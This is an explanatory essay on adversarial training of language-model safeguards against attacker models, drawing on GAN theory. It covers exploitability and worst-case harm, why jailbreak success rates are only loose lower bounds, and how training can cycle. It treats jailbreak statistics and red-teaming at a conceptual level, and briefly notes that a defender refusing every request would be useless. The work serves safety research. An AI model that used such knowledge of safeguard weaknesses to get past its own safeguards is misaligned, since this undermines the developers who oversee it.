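# Does Training Attackers Against Defenders Make a Language Model's Safeguards Converge? Lessons from Generative Adversarial Networks

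## Two-player training, divergences and safety scores

Adversarial training of a language model means building attacks on the model and then training it to handle them safely. In the simplest version, a developer gathers the attacks before training the model on them. In newer versions, a second language model searches for attacks, and the two models learn at the same time by playing against each other. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are an older example of this arrangement. A GAN consists of two neural networks, one that makes samples such as images and one that tries to tell them from real ones. GAN researchers have long disagreed about whether the joint training moves steadily towards a target, settles into a balance, or keeps shifting without doing either. That disagreement carries over to language models, where developers base claims about safety on the results of the training.

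### Jailbreaks, safeguards and reward

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for a crime. Jailbreaks exist because a model learns to refuse from examples, and no set of examples covers everything a user might type. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that one competition found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 production systems. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers with ten tries got past the safeguards about half the time, based on figures developers had reported for models released up to July 2025.

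A safeguard is any measure that makes such harm less likely. Some safeguards are built into the model, as when a developer trains it to refuse. Others surround it, such as filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Developers usually use several, so that one can catch what another misses. The *Singapore Consensus* describes adversarial training as "a standard but flawed defense", but also reports that developers' work on robustness has significantly raised the effort an attacker needs. One reason for the flaw, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is that developers need specific examples of failure to train against. They therefore fix the failures attackers have already found, and attackers find new ones.

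Training usually relies on rewards. The model produces a response, a grader scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. When the scores come from people's ratings, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback. An attacker model can learn in the same way from a different reward. A judge, often another language model, reads the defender's response; the attacker earns reward if the response is harmful, and the defender earns reward if it is safe. Each model's reward therefore depends on the other's current behavior and shifts whenever the other learns. Unlike ordinary training, this process has no fixed target, so it is natural to describe it as a game.

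### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

Suppose one player chooses x to make a number V(x, y) small, and another chooses y to make it large. If one player's gain always equals the other's loss, the game is zero-sum, and V alone describes both players' outcomes. A best response to x is a y that maximizes V(x, y), and a best response to y is an x that minimizes it. The pair (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium when each choice is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

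Some games have no such pair of single choices. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other face. The only equilibrium is a mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose at random, showing heads half the time.

Exploitability measures how far a pair is from equilibrium. It adds up what the two players could gain by switching to best responses:

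exploitability(x, y) = max over y′ of V(x, y′) − min over x′ of V(x′, y)

Adding and subtracting V(x, y) splits the right-hand side into the y-player's possible gain and the x-player's possible gain. Neither can be negative, so the total is zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium, as *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) also states. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for learning in games, calls the total "NashConv" and defines exploitability as the total divided by the number of players. GAN researchers call the total the duality gap. In matching pennies, the total is 2 for any pair of fixed faces, because the loser could turn −1 into +1, and zero for the fifty-fifty pair.

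Equilibrium matters for safety because a defender at equilibrium would have a limit on its expected harm, even against attackers it had never faced. In a zero-sum game, the best average result a player can guarantee against its worst opponent is a fixed number called the value of the game, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that result against every opponent. The limit can still be high, since many attacks may succeed even when neither side can improve, and it applies only to attackers that the game allows.

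### The GAN objective and its divergence

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced GANs with a zero-sum game of this form. The generator G turns random noise into samples, which gives it a probability distribution, p_model. Real data follow p_data. The discriminator D looks at a sample x and returns D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. The objective is

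V(D, G) = average over real x of log D(x) + average over generated x of log(1 − D(x))

Training the discriminator raises V by moving D toward 1 on real samples and toward 0 on generated samples, while training the generator lowers V.

Now hold the generator still and find the discriminator's best response. If x can take finitely many values, V is a sum with one term per value:

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_model(x) log(1 − D(x))

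The discriminator can choose D(x) separately for each x, so it is enough to maximise a log y + b log(1 − y) over y between 0 and 1. The derivative a/y − b/(1 − y) vanishes at y = a/(a + b), and the function curves downwards, so this is the maximum. The best discriminator is therefore

D_best(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_model(x))

A sample that is equally likely under both distributions gets one half. A sample that the generator never makes gets 1.

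The next step is to put D_best back into V. Write m for the even mixture of the two distributions, m = (p_data + p_model)/2. The denominator above is then 2m, and the logarithm in the first average becomes log(p_data/m) − log 2. The second average changes in the same way. Each contributes a constant −log 2, and the two constants make −log 4. What remains is

average over real x of log(p_data/m) + average over generated x of log(p_model/m)

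Both averages are instances of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for distributions p and q is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, gives the short proof that it is never negative and vanishes only when the distributions are the same. Half the sum of the two terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD, and it inherits both properties. So

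max over D of V(D, G) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_model)

When the discriminator is optimal, the generator's loss equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data distribution and the generator's distribution. The loss reaches its minimum, −log 4, exactly when the two distributions are identical.

For example, suppose the real data is half heads and half tails, and a bad generator produces only heads. The best discriminator gives heads a 1/3 probability of being real and tails a probability of 1. V is then about −0.95, while its minimum is −log 4, or about −1.39. Half the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, about 0.22. If a useless discriminator that returns 1/2 for everything replaces the best one, V drops to −1.39, the value a perfect generator would get against the best discriminator. The generator's loss fell because the discriminator got worse, even though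 the generator did not change.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that p_model converges to p_data if the discriminator reaches its best response at every step and the generator's update acts directly on the distribution p_model to lower the loss against that best response. Real training meets neither condition. The updates act on the parameters of neural networks, where the proof does not apply, and in their own experiments the discriminator took only one gradient step for each generator step. They also recommended a different generator loss in practice, because log(1 − D) gives the generator very little signal when the discriminator confidently rejects its samples. With that loss, the game is no longer zero-sum. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) argued in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* that GANs, as people actually train them, need not steadily reduce the divergence.

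*A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2018) describes the loss curves as largely uninformative in practice, since each player can undo the other's progress. It proposes tracking exploitability instead, and shows that for networks of unlimited capacity exploitability is never smaller than the Jensen–Shannon divergence. (The paper uses half of V; for V as written above, the bound is twice the divergence.) Against any fixed discriminator, a generator that copied the data would bring V to −log 4 or lower, so the second term of exploitability is at most −log 4. The first term is −log 4 + 2 · JSD, so the difference is at least 2 · JSD.

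### From generators to defenders

The same structure fits safeguard training. Let H(a, d) be the harm that defender d allows when attacker a goes to work on it, measured for instance by the share of harmful goals the attacker achieves. Define the worst-case harm of a defender as

W(d) = max over attackers a in a stated class of H(a, d)

In a GAN, maximising V over discriminators leaves a quantity that depends only on the generator. Likewise, maximising H over attackers leaves a quantity that depends only on the defender. The defender therefore corresponds to the generator, and the attacker to the discriminator. This pairing follows the models' positions in the formula, though it may seem backwards because attackers write deceptive text and generators make fakes. The generator and the defender are the models one hopes to keep at the end, while the discriminator and the attacker are there to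 find fault with them.

| | GAN | Safeguard training |
|---|---|---|
| Model under improvement | generator | defender |
| Opponent that finds faults | discriminator | attacker |
| Number that depends on both | V(D, G) | H(a, d) |
| Number that depends on the first alone | divergence, from max over D of V | worst-case harm, max over a of H |

The bound on exploitability also carries over. The least harm any defender could allow against one particular attacker is no greater than the lowest worst-case harm any defender could reach. The exploitability of a pair (a, d) is therefore at least the amount by which W(d) exceeds that lowest worst-case harm. If a developer could show that exploitability was close to zero, the defender's worst-case harm would be close to the lowest any defender could reach.

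A known failure of GANs also has a counterpart in defender training. Barnett proves that a generator's best response to a frozen discriminator is to put all its probability on the one sample that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Similarly, a defender fully trained against one frozen attacker only has to handle that attacker's inputs, because its reward doesn't depend on any others.

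The comparison with GANs is inexact in places. A GAN has a known ideal, a perfect copy of the data. A defender can bring harm to zero by refusing every request, which makes it useless, so developers also penalise over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) or reward the defender for finishing legitimate work. In *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, the attacker's reward depends on whether the attack succeeds, and the defender's on whether it completes its underlying task. One player's gain is then no longer exactly the other's loss, and the zero-sum guarantees hold only as far as the rewards approximate a zero-sum game. The order of play also differs. *MAGIC* (2026) models red-teaming (the deliberate search for a model's failures) as a game in which the defender sees the attacker's prompt before answering.

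The meaning of W(d) depends heavily on the stated class of attackers in its definition. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) showed that GAN training can look successful while the generator's distribution remains far from the data. In such cases, only a weaker distance is small, one that counts only the differences a neural network of limited size can detect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that such a distance can be small because the model is good or because the class of discriminators is too weak to detect the difference. Similarly, a low W(d) over a weak class of attackers could mean that the defender is safe or that the attackers are too weak to find its failures.

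Making the class of attackers as large as possible does not solve the problem. With no limit on an attacker's time or number of tries, W(d) may well be near its maximum for every language model in use, so it cannot rank them. Similarly, a strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play and a player who always resigns are both maximally exploitable. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses this example and suggests asking how much training it takes to learn the winning line. For safeguards, that amounts to limiting the class to attackers with a fixed budget of queries or computing power. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that attackers still get through consistently but that doing so takes far more effort than before, which is what one would expect if worst-case harm had fallen at small budgets and hardly changed at large ones.

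### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

Nobody can compute W(d) for a language model. Timbers and colleagues note that even in poker, exact best responses are infeasible to compute once the game has around 10^160 decision points. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) classes the exact calculation for GANs as NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. During training, developers instead see H(a, d) for the current training opponent. Afterwards, they or an outside tester run a fixed test attacker and report its attack success rate, which is the share of its attempts that succeed. An attempt usually means pursuing one harmful goal with a set number of tries.

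Each of these is the result of one attacker. If that attacker belongs to the stated class, and the goals, judge and allowance stay the same, its result is a lower bound on the worst-case harm from that class, and the bound can be loose. Timbers and colleagues measured how loose it was for simple poker strategies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. For a strategy that plays at random, the exploitability was 8.80 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) per game. An opponent trained to exploit the strategy found 8.71 of that, while a search method built by hand for poker found only 5.69. For a strategy that always calls, the exploitability was 2.33, of which the hand-built method found 2.31 and the trained opponent only 1.61. Using either method alone would therefore have badly underestimated the weakness of one of the two strategies.

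Invented attack success rates for two defenders and three attackers show how this can affect a ranking. Defender 1 trained against attacker P and defender 2 against attacker Q, while R is an outside tester's fixed attacker. The attacker class contains only these three.

| | Attacker P | Attacker Q | Attacker R (test) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 (trained against P) | 5% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
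| Defender 2 (trained against Q) | 25% | 30% | 20% | 30% |

Defender 1 looks far better than defender 2 at the end of its training (5% versus 30%) and better on the outside test (10% versus 20%), but its worst-case harm is twice as high. The two available measures can also rank the defenders differently. If defender 1's rate against R were 25% instead of 10%, defender 2 would look better on the outside test, while defender 1 would still look better in training.

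Defender 2 and Q look worse than defender 1 and P, but they are the pair at equilibrium. Q succeeds 30% of the time against defender 2 and would succeed 60% of the time against defender 1, so the defender has no reason to switch. No attacker does better than Q against defender 2, so the pair's exploitability is zero. Defender 1 and P have an exploitability of 55 percentage points, because replacing P with Q would raise the attack success rate by that much. The success rate was higher in defender 2's training than in defender 1's because the attacker was stronger.

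A match against the attacker from the other run would have exposed defender 1. Testing attackers from one run or checkpoint (a saved stage of training) against defenders from another is called cross-play. Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) did this with GANs in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*. They saved 20 checkpoints of a generator and 20 of its discriminator from one training run, played every generator against every discriminator, and found that the generators' average win rate followed an independent measure of image quality. They warn that such win rates are meaningful only within their own tournament, because different opponents would give different numbers. Matches between separate runs can uncover more. In one small game in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), pairs of players that had learned together averaged a return of 30.44,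 while pairs drawn from separate but identically configured runs averaged 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. Two other games showed no such loss. Cross-play finds only the greatest harm among the saved opponents, so it too gives only a lower bound on worst-case harm.

Attack success rates can also depend as much on how they are measured as on the defender. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*). In the paper's experiments on one model, one attack method led another by 32 percentage points, then trailed it by 50 after the number and arrangement of tries changed. The choice of judge matters as much. One attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases by a test that only looked for stock phrases of refusal, but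 in 2.7% by a language-model judge that also graded how specific and convincing the answer was.

Using the same judge for two defenders does not make their attack success rates comparable either. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that if the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is α times the judge's true positive rate plus (1 − α) times its false positive rate. Both of the judge's rates can differ between defenders. In their example, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. False positives can also push a measured rate above the true worst case, so the rate of correctly judged successes is a lower bound on the worst case, but a published percentage may not be.

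### What it would mean for training to work

Let a_t and d_t be the attacker and defender after step t of training. The pair approaches an equilibrium if its exploitability approaches zero. Steady improvement in safety has to be judged by a measure whose definition does not change with the current opponent. Worst-case harm W(d_t) is the obvious choice, and safety improves steadily if it falls, or at least never rises, from one step to the next. Whether the published safety score can be trusted depends on how W(d_t) relates to the success rate of the attacker the developer used for testing.

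The answers can differ. Training might reach an equilibrium even if worst-case harm rises as often as it falls along the way, so a run stopped early could leave a worse defender than it started with. Worst-case harm might instead fall at every step but stall well above the lowest achievable level. Scores against a test attacker that never changes might improve steadily in either case, or in neither.

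Researchers have to judge all three from indirect evidence in language models because they cannot calculate W(d_t). In a small GAN, if they choose the data distribution and keep the generator simple, they can calculate the distance between the two distributions at any training step and see whether it decreases.

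## A GAN that learns where its divergence gives no direction

Fedus and colleagues ran this kind of check on GANs small enough to measure exactly. They were answering an argument from earlier in 2017 that GAN training should fail when the generated samples and the real data do not overlap. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) then has no slope, so it gives the generator no direction to improve in.

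### Two parallel lines

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrated the argument with two vertical line segments of equal length in a plane. Real samples lie evenly along one segment, and generated samples lie evenly along the other, a distance d to the right of the first. The generator can change only d, and a perfect generator has d = 0.

Take any d above zero, and let m again be the even mixture of the two distributions. On the data line only the real data contribute to m, so p_data/m equals 2 there. On the generator's line p_model/m equals 2 for the same reason. Both averages in the JSD are therefore log 2, and

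JSD = ½ log 2 + ½ log 2 = log 2 ≈ 0.69

The JSD is the same for a gap d of 10 as for a gap of 0.001. It drops to zero only when the lines coincide, and its derivative with respect to d is zero everywhere else, so a generator that followed the JSD's slope would never move. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives no direction either, since it is infinite for every d above zero.

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a different measure, the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Here it equals d, so it has a usable slope at every gap. The contrast is less abrupt when the distributions have tails. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) plots both measures for two bell curves as they move apart. The JSD levels off just under log 2, while the Wasserstein distance keeps growing with the separation.

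*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) argues that image GANs are in much the same position as the parallel lines. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into the 12,288 values of a small color image can only produce images that lie on a thin surface inside the space of possible images. Real images also seem to concentrate near a thin surface. Two such surfaces will almost always share only a negligible set of points, and the JSD is then log 2 no matter how close the surfaces are. To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou froze an image generator after 1, 10 and 25 passes through its training data and trained a new discriminator from scratch each time. The discriminator became perfectly accurate, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generated images were very good.

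Worst-case harm over attackers with unlimited time may go flat in the same way.

### Minimax and non-saturating losses

The argument assumes that the generator's updates follow the slope of the JSD. Whether they do depends partly on the generator's loss. In the zero-sum game, the generator lowers log(1 − D) on its own samples, which Fedus and colleagues call the minimax loss. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended using −log D in practice instead, which is called the non-saturating loss. Both losses fall as the discriminator rates a generated sample more likely to be real, but they fall at different rates.

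A discriminator network first computes a score s, which can be any number, and then converts it into a probability, D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Differentiating the two losses with respect to the score gives

minimax: −D

non-saturating: −(1 − D)

| Discriminator's output D on a generated sample | Size of minimax gradient | Size of non-saturating gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
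| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

At D = 0.01, the discriminator assigns a 99% probability to the sample being fake, and the non-saturating gradient is 99 times as large as the minimax one. (Differentiating with respect to D gives 100 and about 1.01, the same ratio.) The minimax loss therefore gives the generator the weakest signal when its samples are easiest to identify as fake.

The pull on an actual sample is each of these numbers multiplied by how fast the score changes as the sample moves. For two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centers 10 apart, the best discriminator's score is the difference between the two log densities, which is a straight line with slope 10. Averaged over the generator's samples, the pull toward the data is almost exactly 10 under the non-saturating loss and less than 0.00001 under the minimax loss. Fedus and colleagues plot two well-separated bell curves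 to show that the non-saturating loss keeps a strong gradient even when the discriminator is optimal.

The parallel lines are harder, because an optimal discriminator outputs exactly 1 on the data line and exactly 0 on the generator's line, and the objective does not constrain its values elsewhere. Arjovsky and Bottou constructed an optimal discriminator that is flat around every sample and so gives the generator no gradient, but a network need not learn that one. Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* that the loss alone does not determine the slope the generator receives, which also depends on the discriminator's architecture and training.

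Suppose the lines are 1 apart, and a partly trained discriminator outputs 0.99 on the data line and 0.01 on the generator's line, with its score falling linearly between them. The score changes by about 9.2 over that distance, so the pull on each generated sample is about 9.1 with the non-saturating loss and about 0.09 with the minimax loss, while the slope of the JSD is still zero.

Part of the dispute was about terminology. Fedus and colleagues complained that critics had written of the "traditional GAN" when their argument covered only the minimax version, which hardly anyone used. The relevant caption in *Wasserstein GAN* now reads "minimax GAN". Arjovsky and Bottou had separately analyzed −log D, the non-saturating loss that people actually used, and predicted unstable updates rather than vanishing ones. They proved that the generator's updates have infinite variance if the discriminator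 is close to optimal and its remaining errors behave like random noise. In their image experiments, the gradients of this loss grew rapidly as the discriminator approached its optimum, and following them made the samples noticeably worse.

### Fitting a line in many dimensions

For their main experiment, Fedus and colleagues placed a line at random in a high-dimensional space and drew real samples from a bell curve along it. Each sample had the form zW + b, where z is a single random number, W sets the line's direction and b its position. The generator used the same formula with its own W and b, so it could match the data exactly, but it started with different values. The discriminator was a network with one hidden layer. Training ran for 200,000 generator steps, with five discriminator updates per step. The results for each setting are averages over 1,000 runs.

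Both distributions are bell curves with known parameters, so the experimenters could calculate how far apart they were. They used the squared Fréchet distance, which is the squared distance between the two centers plus a term for the difference in spread and direction. For two parallel lines that differ only in position, it equals d². Unlike the JSD, it keeps shrinking as the lines get closer.

In a two-dimensional demonstration that began with the generated points and the data on parallel lines, the non-saturating GAN moved its points across the gap and onto the data line. The demonstration shows individual runs, but Fedus and colleagues note that one success is enough to refute the claim that the task is impossible. A generator with more random inputs than it needed, which could have spread its samples over a plane or a larger space, also learned the line, but from a poor starting point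 it sometimes collapsed onto a narrow range of samples.

However, when the number of dimensions grew and the learning rate stayed the same, the plain non-saturating GAN fitted the data less well than the alternatives. It was also the most sensitive to training settings. Its gradient did not vanish with five discriminator updates per step, but the GAN did worse with 100 updates than with 1, 5 or 10. This decline does not fit well with the idea that the discriminator's role is to estimate a divergence, since more training should improve the estimate. It fits better with Arjovsky and Bottou's warning about nearly optimal discriminators, although the experiment does not isolate the cause.

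Fedus and colleagues also tested gradient penalties. These are extra terms in the discriminator's loss that push the steepness of its output toward 1 at chosen points:

penalty = λ · average of (steepness of D − 1)²

One penalty came from the theory of the Wasserstein distance and applied to points between real and generated samples. The other came from a game-theoretic analysis of minimax GANs and applied to points near the real data. Neither derivation gives a reason to expect a benefit for the non-saturating GAN, but both penalties made it more stable and improved its fit. They had the same effects on three sets of images, where the experimenters tried 27 combinations of settings for each model. Non-saturating GANs with a penalty performed about as well as a Wasserstein GAN with a penalty, and needed one discriminator update per step instead of five. The Wasserstein GAN still scored better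 on two of the three image sets by one measure, a separately trained estimate of the Wasserstein distance.

A penalty most likely helps by keeping the discriminator's slope moderate, which is useful under any loss. If so, its success is weak evidence for the divergence that inspired it. Similarly, when a change to the attacker's training improves the defender, it is hard for developers of safeguards to tell why.

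Two gaps in the design limit the conclusions. Every experiment used the non-saturating loss, so the results don't show how much of the success came from that loss rather than from the smooth slope of a lightly trained discriminator. In the example above, the minimax loss would also have pulled the lines together, but a hundred times more weakly. The conclusion that JSD minimization fails also rests on a calculation, since no experiment ran it for comparison.

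The calculation is correct, though. Unless the generator's line falls exactly on the data's line, their overlap is negligible and the JSD is log 2, both before training and after a run that anyone looking at the samples would call a success. The JSD therefore identifies a perfect generator but can't distinguish a nearly perfect one from a useless one. The same is true of exploitability against an unrestricted discriminator, which is at least twice the JSD and so stays at 1.39 or more until the lines coincide.

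### Other divergences that might be falling

Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, accept the observation about the separated bell curves and reject the conclusion. In their view, changing the generator's loss changed the divergence. The argument is short. With the best discriminator held fixed, the non-saturating loss on a generated sample is

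−log D_best = log((p_data + p_model)/p_data) = log(m/p_data) + log 2

The derivative of 2 · KL(m ‖ p_data), twice the KL divergence from the mixture to the data, with respect to p_model at each point is log(m/p_data) plus a constant. The constant has no effect because total probability is always 1. So a generator step against the best discriminator is a step down the slope of 2 · KL(m ‖ p_data), which Shannon and colleagues call the softened reverse KL divergence. For bell curves 10 apart, this divergence is about 48.6 and its slope is about 10, the same as the pull calculated earlier. The plot that Fedus and colleagues used against the divergence view therefore shows a valid divergence gradient.

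Arjovsky and Bottou had already derived the same quantity as KL(p_model ‖ p_data) − 2 · JSD. They thought the minus sign looked like a fault because it seemed to push the distributions apart. Writing the expression as a single KL divergence removes that concern.

Shannon and colleagues tested the claim on a case where the two losses should give different results. The data were an even mixture of two bell curves, but the generator could produce only one, so its best fit depended on the divergence. Over 4,000 generator steps, training approximately minimized the JSD with the minimax loss and the softened reverse KL with the non-saturating loss. This is good evidence that the new divergence describes the end result of training, but weaker evidence about single steps. Shannon and colleagues call the minimization approximate because a real discriminator is never quite optimal, so the generator's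 updates do not follow the slope exactly. They also recommend plotting the softened reverse KL during training, because the generator's loss may not fall even when training is going well.

Their reply does not explain the parallel lines, because its derivation assumes that both distributions give some probability density to every point. The data have no density on the generator's line, so KL(m ‖ p_data) is infinite at every distance above zero. The softened divergence explains the bell curves, but for the lines it gives no more direction than the JSD did.

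Yi, Zhu and Liu (2023), in *MonoFlow*, describe training as a flow. They picture generated samples as particles, each moving in the direction in which the discriminator's score s rises. When the discriminator is optimal, s is the logarithm of p_data/p_model. The generator's loss affects only the speed of the particles, through a positive factor h′(s). Along this flow

rate of change of KL(p_model ‖ p_data) = −average over generated x of h′(s) · (steepness of s)²

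For the minimax loss, h′(s) is D, and for the non-saturating loss it is 1 − D, as in the two columns of the earlier table. Both are positive, so this KL divergence falls at every moment under either loss until the distributions match. With the minimax loss, it falls extremely slowly when the discriminator is confident, because of the vanishing gradient.

Yi and colleagues deny that GAN training amounts to minimizing the divergence that the discriminator estimates, even though this result seems to support that view. The result holds for an idealized process in which the discriminator is always exact and the particles move freely in tiny steps. Changing the generator affects a true divergence in two ways, by moving the samples and by changing the density ratio at each point. The generator's update accounts only for the movement of the samples. To show that this matters, they put a discriminator's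 estimate of the ratio into the formulas for five divergences and trained a generator to lower each result. Only KL(p_model ‖ p_data) led the generator to the data, and the JSD was among the four that failed. A sixth objective, which was not a divergence, also worked because it moved the samples in the right direction.

MonoFlow also needs a finite density ratio, so it doesn't cover the parallel lines. Franceschi and colleagues cover that case by studying networks in the limit of infinite width, where the discriminator's slope is well defined even if the real and generated samples never coincide. In this limit, and with continuous training, they find that the generator lowers a quantity that generally differs from the JSD. They identify this quantity for a simpler loss, in which the discriminator maximizes the difference between its average outputs on real and generated samples. If the discriminator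 also restarts before each generator step, the quantity is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the two distributions after blurring each sample over its surroundings. The discriminator's architecture determines the blur. They leave the quantity for other standard losses to future work, so there is still no formula for what a non-saturating GAN lowers on parallel lines, if anything.

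### One divergence or every divergence

The title *Many Paths to Equilibrium* conflates the claim that the Jensen–Shannon divergence does not explain how GANs learn with the claim that no divergence falls at every step of training.

The experiments establish the claim about the JSD, at least for data of this kind. The generator reached the data while the divergence stayed constant, so the slope of the divergence cannot have guided it. None of the replies disputes this. Shannon and colleagues substitute a different divergence, and Franceschi and colleagues agree that analyses based on the JSD left out something essential. Evidence from larger GANs also supports the claim. *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs* (2019) cites comparisons in which GANs built on different divergences showed no systematic differences in performance, and credits the simultaneous training of the two networks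 instead.

The experiments do not establish the much stronger claim about all divergences. In the parallel-lines run, the gap between the lines, which is the Wasserstein distance, closed. The published results do not rule out that it shrank at every step. Fedus and colleagues conclude only that GANs may approach equilibrium along paths that "do not necessarily minimize a specific divergence at each step". The replies do not establish the contrary either, because their guarantees depend on optimal discriminators, infinitely wide networks or infinitely small steps.

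A falling quantity is useful when people can name it in advance, calculate it, and have some reason to care about it. With enough freedom to choose the measure afterward, they can often find something that went down. The quantity in Franceschi and colleagues' analysis can be named in advance and calculated in the case they solved, but it changes with the discriminator's architecture, much as an attack success rate changes with the attacker.

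Ruling out every divergence at once would require a run in which the generator leaves a distribution and later returns to it. Any number that depends only on the generator and the fixed data would then return to its earlier value, so it could not have fallen at every step. The experiments on lines don't show such a loop, but a GAN with only two parameters can produce one.

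## A two-parameter game that circles, spirals out or settles

The smallest game with such a loop gives each player one number to choose. The defender chooses θ, the attacker chooses ψ between −1 and 1, and the harm is

V(θ, ψ) = θψ

The defender tries to lower V and the attacker tries to raise it. We can think of θ as a bias that leaves the defender open to one kind of attack when it is positive and to the opposite kind when it is negative. The sign of ψ is then the kind of attack, and its size is the attack's strength. V can be negative, so it measures harm relative to some baseline.

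The attacker's best response is ψ = 1 when θ is positive and ψ = −1 when θ is negative, so the worst-case harm W(θ) is |θ|. The ideal defender has θ = 0. If θ must also stay between −1 and 1, exploitability is |θ| + |ψ|, which is zero only at θ = ψ = 0, the game's only equilibrium.

### Learning in continuous time

Ian Goodfellow set this game as an exercise in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017). Let each player follow its own gradient continuously, with no separate steps:

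rate of change of θ = −ψ

rate of change of ψ = θ

Starting from θ = 1 and ψ = 0, the solution is θ = cos t and ψ = sin t. The pair circles the equilibrium and never gets closer to it.

| Point on the circle | θ | ψ | Harm from current attacker | Harm from a test attacker with ψ = 1 | Worst-case harm | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eighth-turn | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
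| Quarter-turn | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three-eighths | −0.71 | 0.71 | −0.5 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Half-turn | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

A developer who tested the defender at the quarter-turn, even against every possible attacker, would find it perfect. More training would then make it worse, because the attacker is at full strength (ψ = 1) and the defender gains against it by making θ negative. By the half-turn, the defender's worst-case harm is back to 1, now from the opposite kind of attack.

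Developers would not see the problem in the scores they usually have. Harm from the current attacker is zero at the start, the quarter-turn and the half-turn, although worst-case harm is 1, 0 and 1 at those points. The score against the fixed test attacker is even more misleading, because it improves steadily from 1 to −1 even though the defender gets worse after the quarter-turn.

After a full turn the defender returns to where it started, so no measure of the defender alone can fall throughout the turn. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) applies this to GANs with an example called the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at the point 0, the generator puts all its samples at θ, and the discriminator gives a sample x the score ψx. The objective is f(ψθ) + f(0). Choosing f(t) = t gives V = θψ, and f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)) gives the original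 GAN loss. In both cases θ² + ψ² stays constant in continuous time, so no divergence between this generator and its data can fall at every moment of training.

With f(t) = t and the limit on ψ, the worst-case harm |θ| is the Wasserstein distance between the generator and the data. This distance has a useful slope at every gap, as it did on the parallel lines, but training still carries the generator past the data. Mescheder and colleagues explain that the discriminator's slope is steepest just as the generator reaches the data. Even a generator that starts on the data gets pushed away if ψ is not zero, because nothing moves ψ back to zero while θ is zero.

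The players circle because of how they learn. If a developer retrained the attacker to its best response before every defender step of size η, each step would bring θ closer to zero by η, and worst-case harm would fall steadily until θ was within one step of zero. The exact circle also depends on the zero-sum loss. Mescheder and colleagues found that the non-saturating loss, which Fedus and colleagues used, converges on the Dirac-GAN in continuous time, but extremely slowly.

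### Steps of finite size

Real training takes steps. If both players update at the same moment with step size η, then

new θ = θ − ηψ

new ψ = ψ + ηθ

Squaring both lines and adding them cancels the cross terms, which leaves

new θ² + new ψ² = (1 + η²)(θ² + ψ²)

Ignoring the limit on ψ, every step therefore multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η². At η = 0.1 this factor is 1.01, so after 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of 1.01^50, or about 1.64. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it. At η = 0.01, covering the same training time takes 1,000 steps, and the distance grows by about 5%. Enforcing the limit on ψ stops the growth, but the parameters keep cycling.

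If the defender moves first and the attacker responds to the new θ, substitution shows that θ² + ψ² − ηθψ stays constant. For η = 0.1 and the same starting point, the distance from equilibrium stays between about 0.98 and 1.03. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proves that simultaneous steps diverge, while alternating steps stay bounded without converging. Alternating updates remain the standard advice for GANs, for instance in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026).

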